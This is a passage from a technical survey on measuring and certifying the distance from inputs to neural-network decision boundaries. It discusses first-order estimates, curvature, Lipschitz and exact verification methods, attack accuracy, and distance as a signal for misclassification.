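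The factor of 2 close to the boundary is also odd. For a smooth network, the first-order estimate normally becomes exact as the distance shrinks to zero, because $r$ shrinks faster than the gap. Either the slope changed greatly within a distance of 0.01, or the calculation was off by a constant factor. The calculation may, for example, have divided the excess of a softmax score over 0.5 by the gradient of the difference between the two scores. That excess is half the difference, so every estimate would be halved. This is only a guess, and it would explain only a small part of the 20-fold shortfall.

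*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports a different pattern after comparing the estimate with DeepFool's distances for several groups of networks. The estimate was accurate for images very close to the boundary and less accurate farther out, but it was often too large. In one group it was too large for all ten networks, while in another it was highly accurate. DeepFool's distances are upper limits, so any estimate that exceeds them also exceeds the true distance. The 2019 result therefore does not hold in general, and multiplying the estimates by a fixed correction factor would not make them reliable.

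The formula works much better on the features that a network's last layer receives. The scores are linear in these features, so the formula gives the exact distance to a tie between two classes, though a third class may score higher at that point. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) compares this formula with a Carlini-Wagner attack on the features. The resulting distances differed by less than 1.5%. Since the formula gives a lower limit and the attack an upper one, both must be close to the true distance. The attack took about a second per image for each class, while the formula took almost no time. But both methods measure distance between features, and a small change in the features may require a large change in the image, or the reverse.

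### Why a poor direction can still give a good distance

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also measured the angle between the gradient direction and the direction to the closest flip point. The angles were well above zero and tended to grow with distance, so they called the gradient direction unreliable. This seems to conflict with the average distance ratio of 1.06, but a moderate error in direction adds little to the distance. If the boundary is flat, a line at an angle $t$ to the shortest path reaches it after $1/\cos t$ times the shortest distance:

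| Angle | Extra distance |
|---|---|
| 10° | 1.5% |
| 19° | 6% |
| 30° | 15% |
| 45° | 41% |
| 60° | 100% |

An average ratio of 1.06 corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. This is still a good match in 200 dimensions, where two directions chosen at random are within 8 degrees of a right angle about 95% of the time. The error matters more if the direction itself is the result, for example when a bank uses it to tell an applicant which features to change.

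The effect of a wrong angle on the distance estimate also depends on the boundary's shape. If the boundary is a sphere centred on the input, every direction gives the same distance. If it bulges towards the input like a ball whose radius equals the distance from the input to the boundary, an error of 19 degrees adds about 14% to the estimate, and a line more than 30 degrees off misses the ball.

For a quick estimate, searching along the gradient is therefore better than the first-order formula alone. It adds only a few dozen passes through the network and, unlike the formula, gives a valid upper limit on the distance. If the line leaves the permitted range, the search has to change direction, for example by holding fixed the features that have reached their limits and moving the others.

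### Measuring the curvature

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded from plots of the softmax score that the boundaries were far from flat. Some of these plots follow the line from an image to its closest flip point. They cannot support this conclusion, because softmax turns even a linear score gap into an S-shaped curve. Other plots follow the line between two flip points, and these are better evidence. If the boundary were flat, the whole line would lie on it and the softmax score would stay at 0.5, but in their examples it does not. The two flip points may be far apart, though, so these plots give little information about the boundary near any one image.

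Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied the boundary around single images on much larger networks. They used ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, two standard image classifiers, trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they used IPOPT to search for the nearest boundary point. They then looked for the nearest boundary point in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeated this until they had 50 directions.

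They did this for networks with ordinary training and for networks with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. The accuracies they print for ResNet-50 give the number of images, out of 100, for which a change of a given l2 length reached another class:

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
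|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |

With ordinary training, the boundary was within 0.25 for 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. The search found a boundary in 50 directions for every image, which would be impossible if the boundaries were flat. A line at right angles to the shortest path runs parallel to a flat boundary and never meets it, so even with a flat boundary for each of the nine rival classes, the search would find at most nine directions.

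Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the 50 they had found, and the distance to the boundary changed smoothly, with few sudden jumps. But they kept only boundary points within the valid pixel range, so they discarded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the network with ordinary training and up to 40% for the other. This probably removed many of the longest distances.

They then measured curvature at boundary points for 50 of the images, using versions of the network with a smooth activation function. At every point, the boundary curved towards the input in some directions and away from it in others, like a saddle, so the class regions on either side are not convex there. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther away. The training method had much more effect than the choice between the two architectures.

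Curvature also provides a partial check on a computed flip point. Paiton and colleagues note that at the closest boundary point, the boundary cannot curve around the input more tightly than a sphere centred on the input and passing through that point. In the earlier example of an input one unit from the centre of a circle of radius 3, the points at distances 2 and 4 both satisfied the right-angle condition. The curvature condition rules out the point at distance 4, because the circle's radius is less than 4. However, a point can satisfy both conditions even when another part of the boundary is closer.

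Paiton and colleagues say that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, and test them on spheres, whose curvature is known. One of these formulas, published by Poole and colleagues in 2016, returns $n$ curvatures in $n$ dimensions instead of $n-1$. Each average error that Paiton and colleagues report for it matches what a single extra zero would cause if all the other values were correct. One extra zero hardly matters for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions.

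### Measuring the size of the boundary

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) instead estimated how much boundary there is near the training data. They chose 100,000 random points close to training images and counted how many were within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. For a flat boundary, this count grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Curvature adds terms that grow faster, so it should bend the graph of the count against $\varepsilon$.

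Burfitt and colleagues used small networks, with one to three hidden layers in the fully connected versions. Among the three datasets they tested, only MNIST showed a bend that they attributed to curvature. Curvature on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 could have gone undetected, because they kept $\varepsilon$ small to avoid its effects and located the boundary with a one-step gradient attack that becomes less reliable at larger distances. Their results are consistent with a linear approximation that works very close to the boundary and gets worse farther away.

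They measured $\varepsilon$ in the l-infinity norm, usually at 0.003 or less, and gave a theorem for converting it to l2. The theorem is missing a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. It puts the average l2 distance to a randomly oriented flat boundary at about 0.8 times the l-infinity distance in high dimensions, but the l2 distance is never the smaller of the two. For CIFAR-10 the correct ratio is about 44, so 0.003 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 0.13. The mistake multiplies every distance by the same constant, so it does not affect comparisons between networks with the same inputs.

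Burfitt and colleagues also varied dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary near the training data was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The claim in their abstract that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is too strong, because the amount of boundary between the classes generally increased with dropout, even while accuracy was improving, and fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

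### Connected regions and star-shaped regions

The ships-and-planes experiment also tested the shape of a whole class region. Of the straight lines between correctly classified ships, 89% stayed in the ship region, and chains of those lines connected all the ships. The least-connected ship had such lines to 220 others, about a quarter of the correctly classified ships if the network was as accurate on ships as on the test set overall.

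The remaining 11% of lines are the best evidence in the experiment that the boundary is curved. If the boundary between the two classes were flat, the ship region would be everything on one side of it, and no line between two ships could leave that region.

The chains show that all the sampled ships belong to one connected piece of the region, though the region may have other pieces that contain none of these images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes an earlier version of this test, which starts with a straight line between two images of the same class. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves its midpoint back inside and tries again with the two halves. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also counted how often a straight line is enough.

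A theorem quoted in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) guarantees that every region is connected if each layer is no wider than the one before, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and can take any real value. The ship network fails two of these conditions, since it widens from 200 inputs to 700 neurons and its activation function, erf, stays between −1 and 1. The evidence that its regions are connected is only experimental.

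The results do not show Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's further conclusion that the ship region is star-shaped, meaning that it contains some point from which straight lines to every other point of the region stay inside. In a solid ball of ship inputs with a small pocket of plane inputs at its centre, most lines between ships miss the pocket, and chains of lines can go around it. But the ship region is not star-shaped, because from any point in it, the pocket blocks the straight lines to ships directly behind the pocket. Supporting the claim even for the sampled images would have required finding a point with an unbroken line to every ship.

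They also gave the star shape as a reason why linear approximations are inadequate, but this does not follow. The region on one side of a flat boundary is star-shaped too, and a linear approximation describes that boundary exactly.

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether a loop inside a decision region can shrink to a point without leaving the region. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop and tried to cover the loop with a surface on which the label never changed. Where the label changed, they divided the surface into smaller patches and moved the new corners back into the region. They tried 1,000 loops on each of six ImageNet classifiers and succeeded with all 6,000. The smallest patches they accepted without checking the interior were about half a brightness level across,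 averaged over the image.

In a control region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to cover loops around the hole when the hole was large enough to detect. On CIFAR-100, it covered all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. Swaminathan and Akgün had adjusted the random networks' scores so that these networks did not give almost every image the same label. Because the method can fail, its success on trained networks makes it more plausible that they form large regions without this kind of hole.

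They do not show that the regions are convex or star-shaped. The first, undivided surface stayed within the region for only 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops, depending on the classifier. The test would also not detect the pocket of planes inside the ball of ships, because in three or more dimensions a surface can pass around it.

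## Proving how far away the boundary must be

Every flip point that a solver or an attack finds proves that the boundary is at most that far away. Failing to find a closer one doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have missed it. To prove a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, we need to show that no input within that distance is a flip point.

The true distance lies between the two bounds, so the search's error can be no larger than the difference between them. If the closest flip point found is at distance 2 and a proof rules out any flip point within 1.6, the search has overestimated the true distance by at most 25%. If the bounds are equal, no flip point is closer than the one found.

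### Limiting the slope

The simplest lower bound comes from a limit on how fast the score gap $g$ can shrink. Suppose the gap changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance anywhere in input space. The smallest such $L$ is the gap's Lipschitz constant. For a smooth network, it is the largest dual norm that the gradient of the gap reaches. After a change $\delta$ to the input $x$,

$$g(x+\delta) \geq g(x) - L\,\|\delta\|.$$

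The right-hand side stays positive while $\|\delta\|$ is below $g(x)/L$, so

$$\text{distance} \geq \frac{g(x)}{L}.$$

With several rival classes, the smallest of their bounds is a lower bound on the boundary distance.

The first-order estimate divides the same gap by the slope at the input, whereas this bound divides it by the steepest slope anywhere. In the two-ReLU example, the gap at (−1, 0) is 2 and the gradient there is zero, so the first-order estimate is infinite. The gap is steepest where both features are positive. Its gradient there is (−1, −1), with length 1.414, so the lower bound is 2/1.414 = 1.414. This is less than the true distance of 2 because the bound uses the slope from a region that the shortest path to the boundary never enters.

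A common shortcut for a deep network is to calculate the most each layer can stretch a change and multiply the results. The product is a valid upper limit on the network's slope, but it assumes that a single change gets the maximum stretch at every layer. Such products, which Szegedy and colleagues computed in 2013, usually give very small lower bounds on the distance to the boundary.

A slope far from the input should not matter if the boundary is nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore used only the slopes within a radius $R$ of the input. If $L_R$ is the steepest slope in that ball, then

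$$\text{distance} \geq \min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L_R},\ R\right).$$

The bound cannot exceed $R$, because the slope may be steeper outside the ball. A larger ball raises this limit but may also contain steeper slopes, so Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the $R$ that gives the largest bound.

The one-feature network from the homotopy example shows how much a local bound can help. Its gap at the input is 1.5 and its steepest slope is 4.5, which gives a global bound of 0.33. But the steep part is near $a = 1.5$, and a ball that stops short of it gives a bound of about 1.2, much closer to the true distance of 1.62. In the two-ReLU example, the local bound is no better than the global one, because any ball with a radius above 1 contains some of the steepest region.

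Hein and Andriushchenko tested the bound on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, the global guarantee was on average 22% of the local one. With dropout it was 13%, so the local guarantee was nearly eight times as large. On MNIST with ordinary training, it was 69%. They calculated a strict limit on the slope in each ball, so these are real guarantees. But the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately, and the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

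### Why a sampled slope gives no guarantee

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues extended the local bound to ReLU networks and estimated the steepest slope by sampling. Their score, CLEVER, can be computed for large image classifiers. For each image, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around it and recorded the steepest slope in each batch. They then fitted the 500 slopes with a distribution that has a finite upper limit and used that limit as $L_R$.

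If the estimated limit is below the true one, the resulting distance is too large to be a guarantee. This happened in the original tests. When the target was the least likely class on Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, 25% of the images had an l2 score greater than the distance at which the Carlini-Wagner attack had succeeded, which is impossible for a true lower bound. On two other photograph classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the figure was at most 4%.

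The distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly every image, but the test only examines the sampled slopes, so it cannot detect a small, steep region that all the random points missed. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) added a version for twice-differentiable networks. This version also estimates its key quantity with extreme value theory, so the same doubt applies.

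### Exact distances for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of input space, one for each on/off pattern of its ReLUs. Finding the closest tie within one piece is a convex problem, which standard software solves exactly. But a network with 72 ReLUs has $2^{72}$ conceivable patterns, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so an exact method has to exclude most of them without checking each one.

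Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each ReLU an on-off variable $s$, as Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer later did. If the ReLU's weighted sum $c$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq c, \quad y \leq u\,s, \quad y \leq c - l(1-s).$$

These conditions force $y$ to be 0 when $s = 0$ and to equal $c$ when $s = 1$. The solver minimises the distance by branch-and-bound on the $s$ variables. Every subproblem here is convex, unlike in the search over categorical features, so the solver finds each one's true minimum and can discard branches safely.

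The limits $l$ and $u$ largely determine the running time. If $u$ is negative or $l$ is positive, the ReLU never switches and needs no variable. Tjeng and colleagues first computed rough limits with interval arithmetic, which combines the ranges of the previous layer's outputs. They then used linear programming, which is slower, only for the ReLUs that might still switch.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier, a program that checks whether any point within radius $r$ of an input belongs to the target class. If one does, $r$ is an upper bound on the distance to that class, and if none does, $r$ is a lower bound. They started with the distance found by a Carlini-Wagner attack and repeatedly halved the interval between the bounds until it was narrower than 0.001. From a starting distance of 0.042 this takes six checks, but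 any of them may take too long to finish.

GeoCert, the algorithm Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis introduced in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), explores the pieces outward from the input. It keeps a list of the flat sides of the pieces it has reached, sorted by distance from the input. It repeatedly takes the nearest side, enters the piece beyond it and adds that piece's sides to the list. The search stops when the nearest side is part of the decision boundary.

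In the two-ReLU example, the pieces are the four quadrants. The input lies on the side between the two left-hand quadrants, so GeoCert can enter both immediately. The next nearest side is the line $a = 0$, at distance 1, which leads to the right-hand quadrants. After that comes the boundary line $b = 2$, at distance 2. Everything else on the list is farther away, so 2 is the exact distance. If the search had stopped early, the distance to the nearest remaining side would still be a lower bound.

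Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming on networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s. These are their average l2 results for 128 images:

| Method | 40 neurons: distance | 40 neurons: time | 70 neurons: distance | 70 neurons: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip (lower bound) | 1.319 | 0.01 s | 1.289 | 0.01 s |
| GeoCert (exact) | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 1.555 | 4.8 s |
| Mixed-integer programming (exact) | 1.607 | 5.8 s | 1.555 | 4.0 s |

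Fast-Lip, which computes a strict limit on the local slope, came within 18% of the true distance almost instantly. On a network too large for either exact method to finish in five minutes, GeoCert proved lower bounds between 1.36 and 2.50 for five images, while mixed-integer programming proved bounds of 1 or 2. Part of this difference arises because the test ran the mixed-integer solver only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

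### How far attacks are from the true minimum

Comparing attacks with one another cannot show how much they all overestimate the distance, but exact methods can. Carlini and Katz's group took ten MNIST images and tried to turn each into the nine other digits, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. The network had 72 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. Their results for the searches that finished were:

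| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Average attack distance | Average true distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack's distance was usually close to the true distance, but in many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the closest point and ended at a worse local minimum. A small step towards the true closest point was enough for the attack to find it, but random steps did not help much. The unfinished searches may have been harder. With ordinary training under l-infinity, the attack distance averaged 0.063 over all 90 searches, compared with 0.042 for those that finished.

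The overestimate was larger in the l2 tests by Jordan and colleagues. The average true distance was 31.6% below the Carlini-Wagner result, which means the attack overestimated the distance by about 46%. Neither experiment included the newer attacks or the combinations that did best in the 2024 and 2026 benchmarks, so today's upper bounds may be tighter.

Fixed-budget attacks miss boundary points too. Tjeng and colleagues compared projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack of this kind, with exact answers for four MNIST networks of the same design. Each network's training aimed for a provable guarantee within a given l-infinity radius. The last two columns include images that the network misclassifies without any change:

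| Radius | Test error | Images that PGD could get misclassified | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At a radius of 0.4, PGD missed almost 10% of the test set. It was most likely to fail when the closest misclassified image was just inside the radius.

Exact distances can also show whether a defence works. The distance found by an attack may rise after adversarial training only because the attack is worse at finding the new boundary. In the 35 searches that Carlini and colleagues completed both with and without adversarial training, the average true distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so the defence had moved the boundary about four times farther away, on average, for those images and target digits.

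### Why exact methods struggle with large networks

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input with a given property is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with one layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a step missing from the original proof that it belongs to NP. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024).

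Limiting the slope runs into the same difficulty. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. Practical methods instead use an upper limit that is larger than the true constant but quick to compute.

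Froese and colleagues also consider the simplest exact method, which goes through every linear piece. With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons each, the number of pieces grows at most like $n^{hd}$. They conclude that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, so the conclusion is no longer supported. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

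Worst-case results do not rule out the possibility that only specially constructed networks are hard to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues against this possibility, because adding random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty.

In practice, running time depends more on how many ReLUs can switch within the search region than on the total number. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each but different training. At a radius of 0.1, an average of 121 ReLUs might switch in the first network and 546 in the second, and the average running times were 3.5 and 136 seconds. They also checked a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 might switch, and ran out of time on only 0.31% of images.

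Those checks used a fixed radius. Finding the distance itself is harder because, without a small radius to restrict the inputs, fewer ReLUs have a fixed state. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that minimum-distance problems were considerably harder than fixed-radius ones, and that only the smaller MNIST networks were manageable. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) still used networks as small as two layers of 40 neurons for exact l-infinity distances.

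### Bounding the outputs and splitting the problem

Modern verifiers usually compute a quick lower bound on the score gap first and tighten it only where necessary. They get the quick bound by bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU that might switch between active and inactive within a ball around the input with linear upper and lower bounds. This gives a linear lower bound on the score gap, and a formula gives the minimum of that linear bound over the ball.

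For the two-ReLU example, take an l2 radius of 1.6 around (−1, 0). The feature $a$ then lies between −2.6 and 0.6, and $b$ between −1.6 and 1.6. Over these ranges, ReLU($a$) is at most $0.1875a + 0.4875$ and ReLU($b$) is at most $0.5b + 0.8$, so

$$g(a,b) \geq 0.7125 - 0.1875a - 0.5b.$$

The right-hand side is 0.9 at the input. Its slope has length 0.534, so it can fall by at most 0.854 within the ball. The gap therefore stays positive, which proves that no tie lies within 1.6 of the input. The largest radius provable with this method is about 1.63, compared with 1.414 from the Lipschitz bound.

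Splitting the ball tightens the bound because the straight lines fit better over smaller ranges. If we treat $a \leq 0$ and $a \geq 0$ separately and recompute the ranges, we can prove that the boundary is at least about 1.94 away. Splitting the second part at $b = 0$ raises the bound to 2, the exact distance. A large network may need an enormous number of splits, but the verifier can drop each part as soon as it has proved that the gap stays positive there.

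Without enough splits, the bounds can be loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared lower bounds from linear relaxations with upper bounds from PGD on ten MNIST images. The upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to make these relaxations tight. This comparison doesn't show which bound is loose, but Tjeng and colleagues found on small networks that the best certified l-infinity bound was less than half the true distance.

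The leading verifier in the 2025 international competition, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. Its developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The program improves its bounds by gradient ascent, splits the problem, and uses the conditions from each split to tighten the bounds again. It also adds linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. A graphics processor speeds up the calculations, and for smaller networks the program can switch to mixed-integer programming. In 2025 the developers added a way to discard parts of subproblems early, which cut the running time by more than half on some control problems.

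The competition's rules give an idea of current limits. Seven tools completed the evaluation, on 25 sets of problems. The time limits for the problems in one set could total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. In a typical problem, a tool must determine whether the class can change within a fixed radius, so measuring a distance would require solving several such problems per image. Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one, which favored tools that gave no answer when they had no proof. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One competitor, NNV, included a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

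### Estimates with a known error

A distance estimate can be useful without being exact if we know its largest possible error. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) obtains such an estimate by searching a grid of inputs. Suppose every input is within half a grid spacing of some grid point, and limits on the slope of the network's outputs show that the class cannot change over that distance. Then the closest input of another class is within half a spacing of a grid point that shares its class. The distance to the nearest grid point of another class therefore overestimates the true distance by at most half a spacing.

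If a grid point lies very close to the boundary, the second condition fails and a finer grid may be needed. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of features. Eleven values per feature give 121 points for two features but more than $10^{816}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Brau and colleagues (2022) instead derived bounds on the error of fast distance estimates. These bounds apply to inputs close enough to the boundary.

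### Building the guarantee into the network

Another option is to limit the slope when designing the network. If no layer can increase the l2 distance between two inputs, the whole network cannot either, and it is called 1-Lipschitz. One way to achieve this is to use activation functions with slopes no steeper than 1 and weight matrices whose largest singular value, the most a matrix can stretch a vector, is at most 1. The difference between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of distance, so dividing the score gap by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the boundary without a search.

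Unlike the tumour classifier, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot increase its output margin without limit by scaling up its scores. But its actual slopes may be well below 1, so the boundary may be much farther away than the bound suggests.

A unit-gradient design aims to remove this difference by giving the score gap a gradient of length exactly 1. Following the gradient downhill then shrinks the gap by one unit per unit of distance, so the path reaches a tie after a distance equal to the gap. The Lipschitz bound rules out any closer tie, so the score gap is the exact l2 distance. This can fail if the gap has kinks. For example, the gap $1 + |a|$ has a slope of length 1 everywhere except at $a = 0$, but it never reaches zero because the downhill path gets stuck at the kink. The gap is then only a lower bound on the distance.

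Limiting the slope does not, in principle, have to reduce accuracy. Suppose any two examples from different classes are at least $c$ apart. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that some function with a slope of at most $2/c$ classifies all the examples correctly, and still does so after any change to them smaller than $c/2$. For instance, its value can be +1 at each example of one class and −1 at each of the other, and move towards zero at the maximum slope away from each example. However, training may not find such a function, and the function may not classify new examples well.

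Larger guarantees have often come with lower accuracy. Hein and Andriushchenko trained a deep CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on steep changes in the gaps between class scores. Attacks then had to move inputs two to three times as far as with standard training methods, while test accuracy fell slightly. Training for a provable guarantee can reduce accuracy much more. In the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues examined, raising the target radius from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the test error from 1.9% to 26.1%. Their CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, also trained for a provable guarantee, misclassified 72.9% of the unaltered test images.

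## What the distance says about a single prediction and a single training point

A small error in the input can change a prediction near the decision boundary, but being near the boundary doesn't make a prediction wrong. In March 2019, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary proposed using the distance instead of the softmax score to judge how likely a prediction is to be correct. They also proposed ranking training examples by distance to find the ones that shape the boundary most. Both ideas worked on their small networks, but later tests on larger ones have given mixed results.

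### What the distance adds to the softmax score

Multiplying the scores in the earlier three-class example by ten raises the winning class's softmax score from 0.876 to almost 1 but leaves the distance unchanged, as in the tumour example. A softmax score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean the model is right 99% of the time. Calibration uses labelled examples held back from training to adjust the scores until the softmax scores match the model's actual accuracy.

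To pick out likely mistakes, we only need to rank predictions from least to most reliable. With two classes, multiplying all the output scores by the same positive number changes the softmax scores but not their order. The softmax score and the output margin also give the same ranking in this case, because the softmax score always rises with the margin.

Ranking inputs by their distance to the boundary can give a different order from ranking them by softmax score, because distance also depends on how steeply the score gap falls. Suppose two inputs both have a gap of 5, and so a softmax score of 0.993. If the gap falls by 5 per unit of distance moving from the first input toward the boundary, and by 1 per unit from the second, their distances are 1 and 5. Distance predicts mistakes better than the softmax score only if mistakes tend to occur where the gap falls steeply relative to its size.

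In a support vector classifier with two classes, the score has the same slope everywhere in the model's feature space, so ranking inputs by the size of their score gives the same order as ranking them by their distance from the boundary in that space. *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) reports a median absolute score of 0.745 for alloys that such a model misclassified and 1.233 for those it classified correctly. The misclassified alloys tended to be closer to the boundary, but the distance gave no information beyond the score.

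### The MNIST study

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained two 12-layer networks on handwritten digits, giving each network a different half of the 60,000 training images. Each network classified its own half perfectly. On the other half, the first network (NET1) was 97.62% accurate and the second was 97.56% accurate, so together they made about 1,450 mistakes.

More than 73% of the classifier's mistakes had softmax scores of 80% or higher. Softmax scores ranged from 31% to 100% for mistakes and from 37% to 100% for correct answers. The mistakes were almost always close to the boundary, while the distances for correct answers varied much more. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that distance to the boundary is a much more reliable indicator of mistakes and that softmax scores cannot identify them.

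The second conclusion does not follow from these figures. Overlapping ranges are weak evidence because a single unusual image can set the end of a range. The 73% figure is also hard to interpret without the same figure for correct answers. If 99% of correct answers scored 80% or higher, about two in five of the images below 80% would be mistakes. A low softmax score would then be a useful warning, although it would miss most mistakes.

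Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also argued that if softmax were a good proxy for distance, plotting one against the other would give a nearly straight line. Even a linear two-class model fails this test, because its softmax score is an S-shaped function of the distance. They did not report how many mistakes each measure would catch for a given number of false alarms, and did not test calibrated scores or output margins.

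The closest flip points also suggested the right answer. NET1 misread the handwritten 8 from the earlier example as a 3 with a softmax score of 98%, although the image was only 0.16 from a tie between 3 and 8. The captions in Yousefzadeh's thesis give the predicted class as 8, but this must be an error, since the thesis lists a distance to class 8 and none to class 3.

For every misclassified image close to a flip point, the correct class was the nearest rival class or tied for nearest. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not define "close" here, and they do not say how often the class with the second-highest score was correct. Finding that class requires no search, and it may have been correct nearly as often.

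### Six mistakes in the breast cancer data

The Wisconsin breast cancer data describe each of 569 breast masses by 30 features. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The average distance to the boundary was 0.022 for mistakes in the test set and 0.103 for correct answers. Every mistake had a softmax score of at least 97.4%, and the average score was above 99% for mistakes and correct answers alike.

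The test set had about 114 of the 569 examples, and accuracy was 94.7%, so the average distance for mistakes is based on about six examples. The difference between the averages for mistakes and correct answers is large, but without the individual distances we cannot tell how many of the 108 or so correct answers were as close to the boundary as the mistakes.

The softmax averages can hide large differences in score, because softmax compresses them into a tiny range. Softmax values of 99% and 99.99% look almost the same, but they correspond to score gaps of 4.6 and 9.2. If the mistakes were near the first value and the correct answers near the second, the output margin would separate them perfectly.

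### Distance and softmax on larger networks

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, compared how well distance and softmax separate correct answers from mistakes, which the 2019 study had not done. They used estimated l-infinity distances for standard image classifiers. One of their measures, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen mistake, so guessing gives 50%.

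They also changed the training. Their method, Radius Aware Training, adds slightly altered images to the training process. If the network classifies a training image correctly, the alteration makes the image harder, which pushes the boundary away. If the network gets it wrong, the alteration makes it easier, so training tolerates mistakes near the correct region and concentrates on those deep inside the wrong one. The results for networks trained this way were:

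| Data | Classes | Network | AUROC, distance | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | WideResNet-28 | 95.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-110 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | WideResNet-28 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-110 | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 86.8% |

Distance was better with 10 classes, about equal with 100 and worse with 1,000. The number of classes may not be the cause, since the ImageNet pictures are also much larger and the networks differ. Yan and Weng say their method beats every other confidence score on every dataset. On ImageNet, this is true of their training method combined with softmax. Their distance score did worse there than the 86.4% that softmax reached on a network with ordinary training.

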